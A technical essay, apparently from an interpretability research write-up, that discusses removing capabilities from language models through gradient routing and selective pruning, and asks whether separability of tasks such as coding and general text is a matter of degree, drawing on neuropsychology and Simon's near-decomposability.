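Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, suggest that pruned models may relearn quickly because it is hard to find exactly the right neurons after training. They instead choose before training which neurons should hold an ability. During training, they block or weaken some of the gradients so that text about the unwanted topic mainly updates those neurons, which they then delete after training.

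Gradient routing was first tested for this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, with stories that mentioned forests or trees as the forget set. To test removal, the model was retrained on 64 of those stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, gradient routing resisted relearning better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. When all had labels, leaving them out was the most robust method. In that case, after a correction for general damage to the model, gradient routing was no better than RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of the unwanted text.

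One experiment routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting that group initially raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on virology and 1.94 on general text. After brief training on general text and then on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on general text. This difference supports the view that the deletion selectively removed what the model had learned about virology, but training on two documents is a very weak test of whether it can relearn the subject.

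Routing may also reduce the number of potential replacements. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption. Once the chosen neurons can help with a topic, they also help predict related unlabeled text. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the topic. If this is right, routing counters redundancy during training, whereas pruning has to deal with redundancy that already exists.

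Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a stricter version against much longer retraining. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved components. For articles labelled as other topics, they switched those components off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled articles could update the whole model.

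Researchers deleted the reserved components, then counted how many tokens of biology text the model needed to match a normally trained model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved components | 92 million |

With the stricter filter as the reference, the ratio is 1.0 for the reserved components and 0.14 for RMU. By this measure, deleting the reserved components left the model with about as little knowledge of biology as if it had never been trained on the articles. This method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text.

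The token counts don't show which components took up biology during retraining, and they apply to a model trained to have its biology neurons deleted. An ordinary model hasn't been trained to work without those neurons, and nothing has discouraged its other components from learning biology too. The result is therefore good evidence that training can prevent other components from being ready to take over, but it is little help in estimating how many such components an existing model contains.

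Even with routing, unlabelled articles may still produce replacements, because they can teach biology to components that the researchers will keep. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. The leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are far too small to show whether the trend holds for the language models people use today.

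## Whether separability is a matter of degree

The 2023 experiments put two claims side by side: backups often take over after pruning, and separability is somewhat continuous. It is tempting to read the first claim as the reason for the second. The argument would go like this:

1. Removing the main components for a task leaves some of the task to backups.
2. Removing those backups costs some performance on the retained task.
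3. Each further loss on the forget task therefore has a price on the retained task.
4. Separability therefore has degrees.

The simpler reason given at the time was that pruning different amounts of a model gave different amounts of separation, which looked like a continuous scale. But if the longer argument worked, finding a backup component would be enough to show that no clean separation exists.

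### Backups with and without sharing

Suppose a model's coding ability depends on a component P, and a backup B restores code performance to 40% of its original level when P is removed. If B serves only code, removing both components does not affect text performance. If B also provides 30% of the model's text performance, removing the last 40% of code performance also removes that 30%.

Pruning B lowers text performance because B also works on text, and the loss would be the same if B were not a backup. In a third version of the model, for example, P always supplies 60% of code performance, and B always supplies the other 40% along with its share of text performance.

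| | After removing P | After removing P and B |
|---|---|---|
| B is a backup used only for code | Code 40%, text 100% | Code 0%, text 100% |
| B is a backup that also serves text | Code 40%, text 100% | Code 0%, text 70% |
| B serves both tasks all along | Code 40%, text 100% | Code 0%, text 70% |

The last two models have identical pruning trajectories. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to remove B first. Text would fall to 70% in both, but code would stay at 100% if B were a backup and fall to 60% if B had been contributing all along.

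Even if removing one ability harms another, the tradeoff may not be gradual. If a single component supplied all of the code performance and 30% of the text performance, the only choices would be to keep everything or to lose both amounts at once. Separability could still vary between models or pairs of tasks, since another model might lose only 10% of its text performance when it lost code. Without evidence that the tasks share components, the argument from backups doesn't establish either this kind of variation or a gradual tradeoff within one model.

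### How well the evidence supports the premises

The evidence for backups is good for attention heads that copy names in small models, but much weaker for a broad ability such as coding. Nobody has traced a backup neuron for code, and rescoring gave no clear advantage in the early rounds on OPT-1.3B.

Backups plausibly also serve the retained task, but this is untested. Heads often implement several relations, so a backup for one task probably contributes to others. An experimenter could check this in GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers, then the eight documented backups, and measuring how much the second removal increases the prediction loss on ordinary text. Removing eight random heads from the same layers instead of the backups would provide a comparison.

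The measured trajectories, including the one for OPT-6.7B, do show a rising price. But selective pruning would produce a rising price in a model with no backups at all, because it deletes the neurons most specific to code first. Suppose three neurons simply add up their contributions:

| Neuron, in order of deletion | Share of code | Share of text | Text lost per point of code |
|---|---|---|---|
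| First | 50% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Third | 20% | 75% | 3.75 |

None of these neurons responds to the loss of another, yet each pruning step does more damage to the other task, relative to the damage it does to the pruned one. In an additive model like this one, the separability percentage equals the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Each neuron's share of text replaces a share of the population, and its share of code replaces a share of income. The coefficient here is 63.5%. It would be zero if every neuron divided its work between the tasks in the same proportion, and 100% if no neuron served both. The 2023 experiments took their measure partly from work on inequality.

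For separability to be a matter of degree, neurons therefore need only differ in how much they contribute to each task. The claim that *each* further loss of one ability harms others is too strong. Making an image classifier forget rockets barely harmed its other abilities, and removing one block of Mistral-7B made it worse at programming instructions but better at mathematics.

### Separability at a threshold

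People who ask whether coding can be separated from general text usually want a yes or a no, which a definition with two thresholds can give. Two tasks separate at $(f, r)$ under a given method if the method can remove at least a share $f$ of performance on the forget task while removing at most a share $r$ of performance on the retained task. Here $r$ is the performance lost, whereas in the earlier formula for the area it was the performance kept.

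More formally, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of edited models that the method can produce. For each model $M$ in the set, let $F(M)$ be the share lost on the forget task and $R(M)$ the share lost on the retained task. The lowest price of removing at least $f$ is

$$r^*(f) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M},\; F(M) \geq f} R(M)$$

and the tasks separate at $(f, r)$ exactly when $r^*(f) \leq r$. The price can't fall as $f$ grows, because a stricter demand leaves fewer models to choose from. Late rises in code accuracy don't disturb the definition either. If pruning round 40 brings some coding back, the model from round 39 is still in the set.

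The two accuracy figures for OPT-6.7B answer several such questions.

| Code accuracy to remove | General accuracy to give up, at most | Does selective pruning manage it? |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | Yes |
| 60% | 15% | Probably |
| 80% | 20% | Yes |
| 80% | 10% | No |

The second row is an estimate. If the price keeps rising between the two measured points, removing 60% costs at most about 13%.

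Each row has a definite answer, but the thresholds vary continuously, and a boundary separates those that give a yes from those that give a no. Much of the disagreement over whether separability is discrete or graded is therefore unnecessary, because people who disagree about whether the tasks are separable may have different thresholds in mind. The boundary that selective pruning finds has steps, since 50 rounds produce only 50 pruned models. Pruning less in each round would bring it closer to a smooth curve, unless the model has a component so important that removing it always causes a jump.

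### What a better method can change

The definition mentions a method because separability can depend on which method is used. Pochinkov and Schoots compared several methods for removing the ability to recognize rockets from the same kind of image classifier.

| Method | Accuracy on rockets | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 93.9% | 89.8% |
| Selective pruning | 0.0% | 89.4% |
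| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| Incompetent teacher | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Further training on the other classes | 60.1% | 85.5% |
| Training a new model without rockets | 0.0% | 90.1% |

If the standard is complete removal with at most one percentage point of accuracy lost elsewhere, selective pruning and synaptic dampening meet it, but the other methods of editing the model do not. The ranking also depends on the class. For mushrooms, synaptic dampening removed the ability completely but lowered accuracy elsewhere by 1.2 points, while selective pruning left 3.0% accuracy on mushrooms and lowered accuracy elsewhere by 0.3 points. Selective pruning would therefore meet a standard of 95% removal for mushrooms, but not one of complete removal.

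Even if modules are discrete, pruning could produce a poor trajectory because the method is poor or because it removes the wrong kind of unit. No measurements so far rule out removing coding ability without damaging other abilities.

The objection has a limit, though, because a claim about how separable two tasks are *in a trained model* has to restrict how much the method may change that model. The last row of the table shows that a model trained without rockets does at least as well on everything else. If a method may retrain the model from scratch, the definition measures whether the tasks need each other, not anything about the existing model. Michaud and colleagues' toy networks raise a milder version of this problem, because the extra training that untangled their tasks also changed the weights.

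Some pairs of tasks would be hard to separate with any method because their content overlaps. The 2023 runs that tried to remove general text and keep code seemed to reach a limit, even in the larger models. One suspected cause was that programs contain comments, and predicting comments takes good general English. If so, part of the loss in code performance comes from the choice of datasets, and reorganising the network would not remove it.

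### Smooth averages

The fairly continuous loss of ability that Pochinkov and Schoots describe is weaker evidence for degrees of separability than it seems, because ability could also decline gradually if the tasks were perfectly separable. Suppose coding consisted of 100 small skills, each with its own group of neurons that did nothing else. Deleting a group would completely destroy one skill, so as the groups were deleted one by one, average accuracy on code would fall in steps of one percent while performance on text stayed the same.

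Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), shows how this kind of smoothness can arise. He trained small networks to map ten-bit patterns to other ten-bit patterns, some by a rule and others arbitrarily. He then removed more and more connections and recorded the total input to each output unit. On average, these totals moved steadily towards zero. An output counted as correct only while its total was beyond a fixed threshold, so an answer could go from right to wrong in a single step though its total had been shrinking all along.

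Bullinaria explains that his damage curves look smooth because they average over many outputs and training items, and because the networks had far more hidden units than they needed. Very few individual contributions were larger than the total they fed into when a network had 100 hidden units, but many were when it had 30. Removing one of these large contributions could make performance on a single item fluctuate wildly.

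A language model's accuracy on 100,000 predictions is an average of the same sort, and one prediction that flips from right to wrong lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point. To find out whether individual skills fade gradually or vanish suddenly, an experimenter would have to follow single predictions through the rounds of pruning, recording the right token's score and whether it ranked first after each round. Related predictions, such as all closing brackets, might turn out to fail together. Coding as a whole could still be partly separable if some of its skills could be removed cleanly and others were shared with text, so a graded result for a broad task doesn't rule out sharp boundaries within it.

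### Sudden collapses

Separability concerns how the loss on one task compares with the loss on another, so a model can fail abruptly as neurons are removed without its tasks being cleanly separable. LLaMA 2 7B was almost unharmed by one small pruning step and collapsed after the next. If it had contained a clean module for toxic language, its trajectory would have dropped straight down the right-hand edge, with general ability intact. Instead, it also lost its ability to predict ordinary text, and its trajectory jumped towards the corner where both abilities are gone.

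The specialised mathematics and code models that failed after losing their most selective neurons are better candidates for clean separation, because the damage looked more specific to the task.

### Opposite deficits in a single network

Selective pruning can remove much of a model's coding ability while keeping much of its ability with general text, or do the reverse. Researchers who study brain damage call such a pair of opposite results a double dissociation. For example, one patient could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. Mancini and Magnuson note that double dissociations were long considered a gold standard for showing that two functions have separate modules.

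In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut produced a double dissociation by damaging one artificial network with no separable components. He and Tim Shallice had built the network in earlier work. They spread each word's spelling and meaning over many units and gave concrete words richer meanings than abstract ones. The network learned to pronounce 40 words by going from letters to meaning to sound, and a group of "clean-up" units helped it settle on a word's exact meaning.

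Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. According to Bullinaria, concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because their meanings had more active features, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Both kinds of word depended on both sets of connections, in different proportions.

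Lesions of the same size could also have different effects, depending on which connections they happened to destroy. A single unusual patient or pruning run is therefore weak evidence for how a system is organised.

Bullinaria had argued that large networks without modules don't produce true double dissociations. He considers Plaut's result compatible with that view, because they still disagree only about whether to call the two damaged sites modules. He suggests avoiding the word. Similarly, whether neurons that matter mostly for code form a module depends on how much a module can contribute to processing other text and still count as one.

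Chater argues that a double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can rule out whole classes of models that can't reproduce it. The opposite deficits produced by pruning rule out the idea that code and text draw on one common resource and differ only in how much of it they need.

Such a resource could produce opposite deficits in two damaged systems. Suppose accuracy on one task falls in proportion to the damage, while accuracy on another stays at 100% until half of the resource is gone and reaches zero when three quarters is gone. After 40% damage, the first task is at 60% and the second at 100%. After 75% damage, the first is at 25% and the second at zero. But if we plotted accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other, every amount of damage would lie on a single curve, whichever task the experimenter was trying to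 remove. Selective pruning of code and of text gives two curves, on opposite sides of the diagonal. Different neurons must therefore matter in different proportions to the two tasks, but this does not show that each task has neurons of its own.

### Modules and communication

Modularity can also be defined without mentioning tasks. *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts from a research project that began in 2022, covers how to measure modularity and what makes it arise. The project's starting definition makes modularity a matter of degree, since a system is more modular the better it can be divided into parts that communicate more internally than with each other. Measuring modularity this way requires choosing a division, and the natural choice is the one that gives the highest score. Treating the whole system as one module has to be ruled out, because a single module has no other module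 to communicate with.

Communication between parts of a network is difficult to measure. Suppose a network counts ducks and shadows in photographs, using a separate set of neurons for each. Many of the shadows belong to ducks, so activity in one set will predict activity in the other even though no signal passes between them. Overlap between the sets of neurons active on two tasks can mislead in the same way. To test for communication, the project proposes setting one part's activations to values that don't match the input and seeing how the other part responds.

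Even a perfect measure of communication between parts of a model would not be enough to determine how separable two tasks are. A part that handles code might take a lot of input from the part that handles text and send nothing back. Deleting the code part would then not affect performance on text, despite the heavy communication. Two parts might also exchange no signals while each contributes half of both abilities. They would be perfect modules by the communication standard, but removing either would harm both tasks equally.

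### When a cut-off is not arbitrary

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. This definition allows a system to have modules even if their separability is a matter of degree.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will be at nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature throughout. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through their overall temperatures.

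Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are no larger than a small number, epsilon. The smaller epsilon is, the fewer systems qualify. His mathematical results concern systems that change over time, so they don't apply directly to a transformer, whose layers run once in a fixed order for each token. But a similar cut-off can be used for transformers, namely the largest acceptable loss $r$ on the retained task.

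A cut-off of this kind need not be arbitrary. Simon points out that in chemistry the strongest links are covalent bonds, which take roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, while hydrogen bonds take about 10. In a substance with only these two kinds of bond, any cut-off between 20 and 70 picks out the same molecules. Bond strength is a matter of degree, but molecules are still real units because there is a wide gap between the strong bonds and the weak ones.

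The best case for discrete modules doesn't require perfect separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Jerry Fodor, the philosopher whose 1983 book made mental modules a central topic, counted a system as modular if it had most of nine features to an appreciable degree. The encyclopedia also describes people who lose the ability to recognise faces, or to see colour or motion, while their other mental abilities remain normal. It calls a system strongly localised if it has circumscribed circuitry that serves that system alone. Being located in one area isn't enough, since the same circuitry may have several uses. Shilov and colleagues came close to building such a system when they reserved components for biology during training. When deleting a part removes almost all of one ability and almost nothing else, "module" is a shorter and more useful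 description than a long list of small differences in how much the deletion harms each ability.

For ordinary language models, the corresponding test is whether neurons fall into distinct groups. If a model had a coding module, one would expect a cluster of neurons that matter for code and hardly at all for other text, with few neurons in between. The 2023 experiments compared each neuron's activity on code with its activity on general text. In Galactica-1.3B, the distributions were mostly smooth, with a small number of feed-forward neurons more than ten times as active on code and some less than a tenth as active. In OPT-1.3B, most feed-forward neurons were more tightly bunched, and a few stood out as specific to code.

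The smooth distributions in Galactica suggest that its neurons specialise in code to varying degrees, while the outlying neurons in OPT could be a small specialised group. A stronger test would measure causal effects instead of activity, by deleting neurons singly and in groups and plotting the harm to code performance against the harm to text performance.
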